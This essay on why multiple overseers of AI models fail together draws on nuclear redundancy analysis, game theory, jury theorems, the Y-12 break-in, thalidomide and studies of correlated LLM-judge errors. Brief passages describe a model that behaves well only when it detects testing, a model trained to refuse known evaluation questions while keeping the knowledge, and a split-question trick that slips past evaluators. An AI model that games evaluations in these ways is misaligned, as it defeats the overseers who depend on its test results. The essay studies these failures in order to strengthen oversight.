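The third step is to estimate the dependence within each group. Nuclear analysts often start with a β of 0.1 to find out which groups matter, then study records of past failures. For each failure, they ask what the root cause and coupling mechanism were, and whether the same thing could happen at the plant they are analyzing. The AI equivalent would be a file of dangers discovered after a model's release. For each danger, the file would need to record which overseers had examined the model, what they had tested, and why they had missed the danger.

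The last stage is to calculate how often all the overseers fail together and how much that rate changes under different assumptions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the three overseers each miss 10% of dangerous models. If the safety team and AISI share half of their misses and the outside evaluator is independent of both, all three miss 0.53% of dangerous models. If the evaluator shares the same half, the figure rises to 5%. Adding a fourth overseer to the first case would reduce the figure from 0.53% to 0.50% if it used the same tests as the safety team and AISI, or to 0.05% if it were independent.

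The grouping deserves more care than the formula. In the 1980s, ten teams from eight countries analysed the same emergency water system at a German nuclear plant, each with its own methods. The NRC handbook reports that most of the variation the analysts introduced arose before any calculation, when they decided which failures to consider. Once they agreed on that and read the data in the same way, the choice of formula mattered little.

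### Where the comparison with engineering fails

Nuclear analysts could use records of past events to estimate how often failures share a cause. One collection in the NRC handbook covers 2,654 events at American reactors over ten years, of which 113 had a common cause. That was still too few to give reliable estimates for any single plant, so analysts pooled records from the whole industry. AI overseers have examined far fewer models, each different from the last, and have no comparable record of the dangers they missed. Such a record would also be harder to compile, because a missed danger looks the same as a correct pass until somebody discovers it.

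A good record would take too long to build up. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a safety system must respond correctly about 4,600 times in a row to give 99% confidence that it fails no more than once in 1,000. By the same calculation, a group of overseers would have to catch about 460 dangerous models in a row even to show, with the same confidence, that they jointly miss no more than one in 100. Assuming that the overseers fail independently doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs.

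The other major difference is that damp air reaches both pumps by chance, while people who want to misuse a model look for the weakness that every overseer missed. They can also tell each other when they find it. In the earlier example, three overseers together missed 1.7% of dangers because only a tenth of the dangers were hard. If attackers concentrate on the hard ones, the overseers together miss 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 17%, of them.

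A developer that knows which questions AISI will ask can train its model to refuse them without removing the underlying knowledge. Any other overseer that asks the same questions would then pass the model too. A model that could recognise tests and behaved well only during them would be worse, because it could defeat every overseer that judges models by their answers, and β for those overseers would be close to 1.

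Unlike backup pumps, overseers also react to each other. An evaluator with a small budget may skip the virus tests if it believes AISI is running them.

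## How can adding overseers make oversight worse?

An overseer is *shirking* when it makes less effort because it expects others to do the work. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) described shirking as one of three ways extra safeguards can backfire.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, by the American political scientist Scott Sagan, warns that doing so could increase the risk of an attack succeeding.

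### Three ways to backfire

The first problem is that an extra part can add a new way for the whole system to fail. An aircraft that can fly on one engine is safer with two, but a fire in either engine may destroy it even if the other is running well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engine stops on one flight in 1,000 and has a fire that destroys the aircraft on one in a million. Out of a million flights, the aircraft would crash about 1,001 times with one engine, 3 times with two, and 4 times with four, so the second engine is well worth having but the fourth does harm.

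The beta factor assumes that the shared cause is equally likely however many safeguards there are, so an extra safeguard may be useless but can't be harmful. Sagan, however, argues that each added safeguard brings its own danger. At a nuclear site, a new guard may secretly work for the attackers. In AI oversight, the danger could be a leak, because an evaluator that keeps a list of the forty questions with the model's expert answers is one more place from which somebody could steal them.

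The second problem is shirking. Psychologists have studied one version, the bystander effect, in which each witness to an emergency is less likely to help when others are present. Sagan argued that shirking could affect even elite military units.

The third way is *overcompensation*, in which people who feel better protected take more risks. The managers of a well-guarded site may open more facilities that need guarding, or work the existing ones harder. Similarly, a developer might release riskier models because several outside bodies will test them.

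The amount of extra risk that would cancel the benefit of a second overseer depends on how correlated the overseers' misses are. If the second overseer is independent of the first and misses one danger in ten, the developer would have to release ten times as many dangerous models to cancel the benefit. If the second catches only half of what the first misses, twice as many would be enough. Overcompensation is therefore most harmful when people wrongly think their overseers are independent.

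### How many guards are too many?

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, agreed in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that guards affect each other's performance, and added some problems that Sagan had not mentioned. A site that expands its guard force in a hurry may overwork its guards, check recruits less carefully and hold down pay. But Bunn thought these arguments showed only that officials should choose the number of guards carefully, not that extra guards would bring no net benefit.

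To illustrate shirking, Sagan supposed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried other assumptions. In one, each extra guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, and in another, by 0.95. In a third, a lone guard is only 10% effective, but each extra guard makes everyone 1.2 times as effective until the force reaches ten. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption, if the guards are otherwise independent.

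| Guards | Sagan: subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 | Guards encourage each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 9 | 0% | 87% | Almost 100% | 99% |

On Sagan's assumption, two guards are best and six are useless. Bunn found it implausible that guards' effort would collapse so quickly as more were added, because many facilities employ large guard forces and the people who run them evidently think it worthwhile. This isn't strong evidence, since Sagan's complaint was that such people add guards too readily. There was no public data to show which assumption about effort was right.

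Interviews give some support to the last column. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack, because they would be hopelessly outgunned and expected their colleagues to run too. A larger force might persuade them to stay and fight. Similarly, an AI evaluator that depends on a developer for access may hesitate to be the only one accusing it, but speak up if two others have found the same danger.

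Extra guards can also reduce the harm a traitor can do. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers would put the site in serious danger, but one among 20 would matter much less. A larger force can also ensure that no guard does a critical job alone.

Bunn also questioned measuring effectiveness against a fixed threat. Guards who can reliably stop three attackers might be helpless against ten, so a larger force may be useful even if it does no better against three. Similarly, more AI overseers could cover more kinds of danger, a benefit that doesn't appear in a calculation about one virus trick.

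He suggested using mock attacks to measure how guard forces of different sizes perform. But guards know when a test is taking place, and he recognised that this would tend to hide shirking, among other things.

### Simulating a guard force

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation. As an earlier version of the work describes it, the simulated country starts with eight guards but needs ten. Its officials notice the shortfall after a delay and hire guards in proportion to it, as far as their budget allows. Without side effects, security rises to the desired level and stays there.

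The result changes when some guards may be infiltrators. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that infiltration becomes more likely when the force outgrows the officials' ability to supervise it. Security then improves at first but falls before reaching the desired level. The officials respond by hiring more guards, which lets in more infiltrators.

Shirking alone wasted guards but didn't make the policy backfire. It did make infiltration worse, because officials hired more people to make up for the lost effort. However, the simulation assumed that guards' effectiveness never falls below 55%. With 12 guards, each is 70% effective, so together they do the work of 8.4 guards who don't shirk, which is less than the work of ten. With 20, each is 55% effective and together they do the work of 11. Hiring enough guards will therefore always make up for the shirking, whereas in Sagan's example effort falls to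 zero and no amount of hiring would help.

Overcompensation alone did not cause a backfire either. Officials opened more facilities when they felt safe and used them less when they felt unsafe, which even reduced the effect of infiltration. Over a longer period, though, the growing number of facilities needed more guards, and infiltration eventually became a serious problem even when the attackers had started out weak.

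This comparison is less reassuring for AI because some risks are harder to reverse. A worried site manager can reduce the work at a facility, but a developer that has let the public download a model cannot take back the copies.

Ghaffarzadegan recommended that officials improve their ability to supervise guards as they hire more. For AI, this would mean checking the security of each new evaluator before giving it dangerous material.

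### Waiting for someone else to check

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) described a game that shows why shirking can be rational. Suppose *n* overseers each decide whether to check a model for a danger. If at least one checks, every overseer gains *b*, but each one that checks loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. If nobody checks, they all get nothing. Each overseer wants the danger caught but would prefer that someone else check.

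In the solution where all the overseers behave alike, each checks with the same probability. An overseer will leave its choice to chance only if checking and not checking are equally good for it. If *r* is the probability that any one overseer doesn't check, this requires

*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *r*^(*n* − 1))

The left side is the payoff from checking. The right side is the benefit multiplied by the chance that at least one of the others checks. Rearranging gives *r* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1)), so that

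P(nobody checks) = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1))

Suppose that the effort of checking is a tenth of the benefit each overseer gets from a catch, after allowing for the chance that there is nothing to catch. A lone overseer always checks. With two overseers, each checks 90% of the time, and with ten, only 23%. The chance that nobody checks rises with the number of overseers, as the middle column of the table shows.

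| Overseers | Nobody checks | All miss the danger, if each check has a 10% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 3% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 8% | 8.7% |

A lone overseer looks perfect in the middle column because a check in the game never fails. In the last column, each check independently misses one danger in ten. A second overseer then helps a great deal and a third undoes part of the gain, but it would take 22 overseers to do worse than one.

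Both columns also assume that the overseers have the same costs and benefits and decide at the same time without talking to each other. The game also has solutions in which exactly one overseer always checks and the rest never do. Overseers could reach one of these by agreeing on who will test for viruses, or a law could assign the job.

Experiments support only part of the theory. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once, nearly all of them in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. If at least one person volunteered, everyone in the group earned €10, but each volunteer paid €5 in some groups and €8 in others. All 16 groups of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, although according to the theory, nearly half of the groups of 15 should have had none at the lower cost, and almost four-fifths at the higher cost.

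The groups of three did much worse. A third of them had no volunteer when volunteering cost €5, and 59% had none when it cost €8. This matters for AI because only three bodies tested the imagined model for viruses, and a group that small can't count on somebody volunteering by chance.

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, larger groups were also less likely to end up with no volunteer. Goeree and colleagues explained this by allowing for some randomness in people's choices. The experiments therefore give good reason to expect shirking, but much less reason to expect that it will outweigh the benefit of having more people.

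Overseers can also shirk by looking less carefully. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng 2005) models a team in which each member chooses a miss rate, and a lower rate takes more effort. If an error gets past the whole team, every member receives the same punishment. Adding a member makes the others less careful, which can make the whole team less reliable.

Whether adding overseers reduces the team's misses depends on how quickly the effort required rises as each overseer's miss rate falls. If halving a miss rate always takes the same effort, whether from 40% to 20% or from 10% to 5%, the drop in each overseer's care exactly cancels the benefit of the extra checks. For example, if a lone overseer would choose a miss rate of 10%, two would each choose about 32% and three about 46%, so the team would still miss 10% of dangers. When each halving takes more effort than the last, as seems likely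 for AI tests because evaluators can ask the obvious questions first, adding overseers does reduce the team's misses.

These models assume that every overseer wants the danger caught. Ting considered agencies whose aims may differ from those of the politician who gives them a task. Having several agencies can help the politician when their aims conflict with hers, but it helps less if even one of them has similar aims. Shirking can then make several agencies less effective than one. The politician may also not need a second agency if she can take the job away from the first.

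By this reasoning, a government that trusts its own AI institute would gain less from adding another overseer than a government that relies on evaluators with priorities that differ from its own. But even a government that trusts its institute would have reason to add an overseer that looks for different dangers.

### The break-in at Y-12

Y-12 is a site in Tennessee where the US Department of Energy (DOE) processes and stores uranium for nuclear weapons. Its planned security budget for 2012 was about $150 million, and it had a reputation as one of the most secure places in the country. Before dawn on 28 July that year, three trespassers cut through three fences and defaced the building that holds its highly enriched uranium. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes how one safeguard after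 another failed.

The alarms worked, but one officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another pointed a camera at the area but didn't notice the trespassers in the picture. A fixed camera covering the place where they got in had been broken for about six months. When the trespassers beat on the wall with a hammer, guards assumed they were maintenance workers. The first officer to arrive noticed them only when they walked up to his vehicle to surrender.

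The people checking the guards had been no more alert than the guards. One contractor ran the security equipment and another supplied the guards. Federal officials at the site based their favourable quarterly reports on the contractors' self-assessments, and headquarters used those reports to give the contractors high ratings. An independent review that May was also favourable, but it covered only the alarm system. The EU's file on the imagined virus model had the same weakness, because it repeated the developer's account.

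Parts of the story look like shirking. Contractor and federal officials both received a daily list of broken equipment, but neither group worked out how much the combined faults weakened the site's defences. The federal officials gave another explanation, saying they believed the rules prevented them from demanding repairs as long as the contractor had a temporary substitute, such as sending a guard to look when a camera was broken. A senior official thought that false alarms and the overuse of these substitutes may have made the guards complacent.

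Y-12 also showed signs of overcompensation. Headquarters planned to cut security spending, partly because the site had better technology, and the guard contractor ended nightly patrols inside the site. Officials had also left out a barrier that would have slowed intruders. One official defended the omission by pointing to the building's other security features, though others blamed the budget. The DOE Office of Inspector General concluded that confidence in Y-12's security was unjustified and may have led to complacency.

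The Y-12 break-in is weaker evidence that adding guards makes a site less safe, because the contractor had been reducing patrols, and more patrols might have caught the trespassers sooner. It is better evidence that safeguards can look strong as designed while each relies on another that isn't working. After the break-in, the government put the guards and the equipment under the same contractor.

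A later inspection showed how hard it could be to collect the data Bunn wanted. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that, the day before the guards were due to take a test, an inspector found a copy of it in a guard company official's vehicle. The inspectors had to rewrite the test.

### Warnings without a documented response

The best evidence on what happens after a warning in AI comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports on advanced AI models, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 findings, of which 211 described a possible safety hazard, by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks, in a model or developer the researchers could identify.

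Casper and his co-authors judged that 179 findings met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and if the company documented it publicly and linked it explicitly to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

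Documented action followed only 14% of these warnings, whereas the earlier example supposed that a developer heeds warnings about half of its dangerous models. The true share could be higher than 14%, because a company may fix a problem privately or without crediting the evaluator.

The study also does not prove that overseers shirk. The evaluators in it found and reported the hazards, so whatever went wrong happened afterward. To detect shirking, researchers would need to find out whether evaluators test a model less thoroughly when they expect others to test it too.

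## When do many judgements beat one, and when do overseers copy each other?

A shirking overseer gathers too little evidence of its own. But an overseer can also test a model properly and then disregard its result because every earlier overseer reached the opposite verdict. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much evidence the earlier verdicts provide. The oldest approach to this question comes from a theorem about juries.

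### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet studied groups that choose between two answers by majority vote, as a jury chooses between guilty and innocent. He assumed that every member is competent, meaning right more than half the time, and that members make their mistakes independently. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the chance approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

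If each judge is right two times in three, a single judge is wrong 33% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 26% of the time, and a majority of nine 14%. A minister who reads nine reports and goes with most of them relies on the same arithmetic.

If each judge is right only one time in three, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge, and a majority of nine is wrong 86% of the time. Overseers of the imagined virus model are in this position if they all ask the dangerous question in one piece, and adding more of them would only make the wrong verdict look firmer.

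Extra judges can also do harm if they are competent but weaker than the existing ones. If a judge who is right 90% of the time decides by majority vote with two independent colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, the group is right only 79% of the time.

It is hard for judges to be both competent and independent. Judges who see the same misleading evidence tend to be wrong together, so they aren't independent. We could restore independence by considering only cases with the same shared evidence, but the judges would then no longer be competent in the misleading cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the theorem that allows for this and reaches a more modest conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shared evidence points the right way for 90% of models, and that each judge reads it correctly 70% of the time. One judge is then right 66% of the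 time. The majority of a larger group is right more often, but never more than 90% of the time, because the evidence misleads most judges about the other 10% of models.

Krishna Ladha's *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (1991) extended the theorem to correlated votes, showing that a very large group is still almost certain to be right if the average correlation between its members' votes is small enough.

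A group with an opinion leader shows how small the correlation between members' votes may have to be for a majority to be reliable. Suppose that each member's own judgement is right two times in three, but that each follower copies the leader half the time. A majority of nine is then wrong 31% of the time, hardly better than the leader's 33%. In a very large group, the majority is almost always right if followers copy less than a quarter of the time, because those who think for themselves can outvote a mistaken leader. If followers copy more often than that, the majority is right only when the leader is. When they copy exactly a quarter of the time, the correlation between any two followers' votes is only about 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always vote alike.

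### What ten similar judges are worth

Overseers may also give estimates, such as the chance that a model would help a novice make a virus, and an official may average them. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of correlated sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If each estimate has an error variance of σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* estimates has a variance of

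σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

The average of *k* independent estimates has a variance of σ²/*k*. The two are equally precise when

*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

This is the *effective number* of independent judges. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent judges. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so adding judges with this correlation can never raise it above about 3.3.

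| Correlation between errors | 3 judges are worth | 10 judges are worth | No number is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Human experts often agree closely. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its page sales from the same five pieces of information. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures can't go straight into the formula, because they measure how closely the forecasts agree, not the errors, and two perfect forecasters would agree completely without making any errors. But they suggest that a tenth expert often adds little.

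Broomell and Budescu found in a mathematical model that correlation between pieces of information was especially important to how much experts agree. Two experts who rely on different facts will still agree if those facts usually support the same conclusion. Two AI evaluators could likewise use entirely different questions and get the same result if both sets measure whether a model refuses direct requests.

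The effective number applies to averages, and it can understate how useful a second overseer is for catching dangers. If two overseers each miss a danger with probability *m*, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, they both miss it with probability *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*). With a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.3, that is 3.7%. The pair is worth only 1.5 independent judges when someone averages their estimates, but the second overseer still catches 63% of the dangers the first one missed.

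### How a cascade starts

Judges can err together because they watch each other, as well as because of what they share. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) how sensible people who decide one after another can end up ignoring what they know.

Suppose overseers examine, one after another, a model that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each has private evidence that points to the correct verdict two times in three. Each publishes a verdict but not the evidence, and wants only to be right.

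The first overseer follows its evidence, so everyone can work out from the verdict what that evidence was.

If the second overseer's evidence agrees with the first verdict, the overseer gives the same verdict. If its evidence disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and the overseer tosses a coin.

Suppose the first two overseers have both said "safe", but the third overseer's evidence points to danger. That evidence cancels out the first overseer's. The second overseer's verdict is weaker evidence, because it may have come from a coin toss, but it still makes the odds 5 to 4 in favour of "safe". The third overseer therefore says "safe" too, against its own evidence.

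The fourth overseer knows that the third would have said "safe" regardless of its own evidence, so it learns nothing from that verdict. It is therefore in the same position as the third and also says "safe", as does every overseer after it. This is an *information cascade*, a sequence in which later judges follow earlier verdicts and ignore their own evidence. If the first two overseers disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the third judges as if it were the first.

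On average, the first two overseers will both label five out of nine dangerous models "dangerous" and two "safe". They will disagree about the other two, and the process then starts again with the same odds. In the long run, two in seven sequences (29%) settle on the wrong answer. A majority of nine overseers who couldn't see each other's verdicts would be wrong half as often.

Adding overseers to the sequence hardly helps, since the third is wrong 29.6% of the time and the hundredth 28.6%. Better evidence helps more, but even if each overseer's evidence is right 90% of the time, the sequence is still wrong 6% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for a majority vote of nine independent overseers.

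The overseers make exactly the same choices whether half of all models are dangerous and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, or nine models in ten are safe and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The first pair of assumptions may seem unrealistic, but errors in the two can offset each other.

### What breaks a cascade

In a cascade, a hundred identical verdicts rest on the evidence of at most two overseers, which makes the cascade fragile. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that public evidence slightly weaker than what each judge holds privately can be enough to make the next judge use its own evidence again. They calculated that a line of 1,000 judges, whose private evidence is right 75% of the time, ends in the right cascade 81% of the time with no public evidence. This rises to 86% with an average of one public release somewhere along the line, and to 98% with an average of ten.

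A judge who is only slightly better informed than the others can also break a cascade. In the earlier example, the others' evidence is right 67% of the time. An overseer whose evidence is right more than about 71% of the time would trust that evidence over any number of identical verdicts from a cascade.

The best-informed judge should therefore go late. If it goes first and everyone knows that it is the best, the second judge will copy it rather than toss a coin when their evidence conflicts, and the whole line will be exactly as reliable as its first member. AI oversight tends to run in this unfavourable order because the developer's safety team knows the model best and tests it first.

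### Reading an earlier report

A later overseer gains most from an earlier report that includes evidence as well as a verdict. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that when judges can see their predecessors' evidence, each new piece adds to what later judges know, even if the judge who found it went along with the majority. Enough contrary evidence will eventually change the verdict.

Suppose the safety team in the imagined case had published only that the model passed its virus tests. The outside evaluator, who had two weeks, might reasonably have tested for hacking instead, and the team's report would have taken the place of an outside virus test. If the team had also listed the kinds of question it asked, the evaluator could have seen that nobody had tried splitting a question into parts, and might have used the two weeks to find the forty-question trick.

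An evaluator isn't always wrong to rely on an existing test instead of running its own, since repeating a thorough test may waste money. This does harm when the evaluator then writes that the model "appears safe" on viruses and a minister counts that as a second check, much as intelligence analysts may count one source several times.

Publishing evidence early can also do harm. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example in which weak public evidence, released before anyone has decided, leaves some later judges worse off. They learn a little from the evidence but less from the first verdict, because that verdict now depends partly on evidence they already have. A leaked preliminary result could affect AI evaluators in the same way, even if it was reported honestly. Overseers can limit the damage by recording their own verdicts before they read anyone else's.

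### Deference and fear

An overseer in a cascade believes the verdict it gives, but another overseer may say "safe" while believing the model is dangerous, because it fears losing its access or looking foolish if it objects alone. Bikhchandani and colleagues treat such pressures as separate causes of conformity, and cite work by Scharfstein and Stein on managers who imitate each other to protect their reputations.

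Overseers who defer to earlier verdicts and overseers who are afraid to dissent look the same from outside, but they respond differently to new evidence. A cascade of deference is no stronger after a hundred verdicts than after three, and a little new evidence can overturn it. Fear of dissenting alone grows as more overseers agree, and new evidence may not help, because the frightened overseer already had enough evidence. It needs protection from retaliation, or another overseer willing to dissent first. One way to tell the two apart is to ask overseers in confidence what they think. Those who defer will repeat their public verdict, while those who are afraid may give a different one.

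### When the judges are AI models

A test can produce tens of thousands of answers, far more than an evaluator's staff can read, so evaluators often have another AI model grade them. Some use a panel of models and take a majority vote, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this hope on more than 350 models. One dataset, from the public leaderboard Helm, contained 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

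Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people might well agree on those too. But tempting answers don't easily explain why some pairs of models agree much more than others. Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar mistakes. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and design. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

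Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at what such similarity does to grading. They first needed a measure that didn't confuse similarity with accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. Their measure, called CAPA, is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

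where the expected agreement is that of two unrelated models with the same accuracy. CAPA is 0 for unrelated models and rises towards 1 as their mistakes coincide. It also takes account of how confident each model is in each answer.

Researchers had nine models grade the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. They measured each model's accuracy separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation arose because better models both earned higher scores and resembled the judges more. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Meta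 model 67% correct, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions and the Meta model scored 51%.

In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes. Harder questions didn't seem to be the main reason. The researchers acknowledge that their correlations don't prove that similarity causes the higher scores, and that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

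Work in 2026 confirmed the main result and expressed it in terms of the effective number. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from independent judges with the same error rates. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Differences in difficulty, measured by how much the annotators disagreed, explained only a small part of the shortfall.

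Using several copies of one model is worse still. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among copies of one Qwen model, so nine copies are barely better than one. Mixing model families under the same instructions didn't make the errors independent.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared newer and more accurate judges, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The judges picked the better of two answers. The table shows how three of the panels did on 400 general comparisons and on 300 from a dataset made for safety training. Anyone can download the "open" models. The mixed panel also includes three Gemini models.

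| Panel | Worth, on general comparisons | Majority right, general | Worth, on safety comparisons | Majority right, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 2.8 judges | 70.5% | 2.3 judges | 69.0% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.4 judges | 93.3% | 1.4 judges | 68.0% |
| Six leading models and five open ones | 3.8 judges | 91.5% | 3.1 judges | 71.3% |

The three leading models from different companies were worth only 1.4 independent judges, and on the general comparisons two of them made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. They were still the best panel on those comparisons because each was right more than 90% of the time. Two of them were both wrong on roughly 5% of comparisons, while a typical open model by itself was wrong on a third. An overseer that chose its graders only for independence would have done worse. On the safety comparisons, where the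 leading models lost most of their advantage, the mixed panel did best.

Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues used votes from ten open judges to compare pairs of answer sets. When they treated every vote as separate evidence, up to 28% of the comparisons showed a significant difference that disappeared once they accounted for the judges voting on the same items.

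Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. The 2026 study *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined cases in which one grading model had been confidently wrong, and found that the middle verdict of three other models repeated the wrong answer in 82 of 83 cases. The answer key may sometimes be at fault when so many judges disagree with it, but an overseer without a key would have had no warning either way.

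Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that two organisations with different staff, managers and budgets can still share blind spots if they license the same model for grading. To test whether a checker is independent of the system it checks, he proposes planting known flaws from an unrelated source and comparing the checker's miss rate on those with its miss rate on the system's own flaws. If it misses 10% of the planted flaws and 30% of the system's own, the checker and the system fail together three times as often as they would if they were independent.

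The choice of grader matters most when overseers test for dangerous skills. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, because a judge can't recognise a right answer to a question it would get wrong. An evaluator that uses last year's model to grade a new model's advice on viruses could therefore mark expert help as nonsense and pass the new model as safe. Any other overseer using the same grader would probably make the same mistake on the same answers.

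## Have separate national reviews caught dangers that others approved?

National drug regulators often judge the same evidence, because the company that wants to sell a medicine usually runs the trials. But each regulator has its own staff and standard of proof, and a few have kept out drugs that did harm elsewhere.

### Thalidomide

Thalidomide went on sale in Europe as a sleeping pill in about 1957. The American company Merrell applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960. Supervisors at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review, so the agency gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the month before. In an oral history published by the FDA, Kelsey recalls that a drug was approved automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected.

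Kelsey and two colleagues objected repeatedly. The chemist, who could read German, found mistakes in Merrell's translations of the original research. The pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorbed the drug poorly, which might explain why large doses did them no harm. Kelsey thought many of the roughly 30 doctors' reports were testimonials, and she asked for better clinical studies. Merrell kept calling because it wanted the pill in the shops before Christmas, when such drugs sold best.

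Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who developed painful tingling in their limbs after taking thalidomide for some time. European labels already warned of this nerve damage, but nobody had told the FDA. She asked Merrell to find out whether American patients had suffered it. She also asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, since a drug that could damage an adult's nerves within months might harm a fetus exposed for as long. Merrell had studied only late pregnancy and was unwilling to do more, though it offered to put a warning on the label. In a letter quoted in UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, Kelsey told the company that the "burden of proof that the drug is safe" lay with the applicant.

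On 30 November 1961 Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide, which doctors had begun to link to babies born with deformed limbs. Merrell dropped its American application on 8 March 1962. By then it had supplied the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for supposed trials. The FDA learned of about 17 affected children born in the United States, and in about half the cases the drug had come from abroad.

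Kelsey kept thalidomide off the US market by insisting on evidence of safety that nobody had. She did not know that the drug caused birth defects, and the news surprised her. A reviewer who demands such evidence can stop a danger that no one has thought of, such as the forty-question trick, but will also delay many safe products.

Thalidomide is weaker evidence that a second review catches what a first one misses, because many of the countries that sold it may not have had a review comparable to Kelsey's. The FDA says the drug was on sale in dozens of countries, but Kelsey recalls that other countries adopted rules like America's afterwards.

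The American refusal could also have helped doctors elsewhere identify the cause, because they could compare Germany with a country where thalidomide was not on sale. H. Weicker, who was investigating the German deformities, asked American medical centres whether they had seen an increase. Only Cincinnati, where Merrell was based, reported any cases. But Weicker wrongly believed that thalidomide was on sale throughout the United States, so the lack of cases outside Cincinnati seemed to rule out the drug as the cause.

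### Two drugs that Europe allowed

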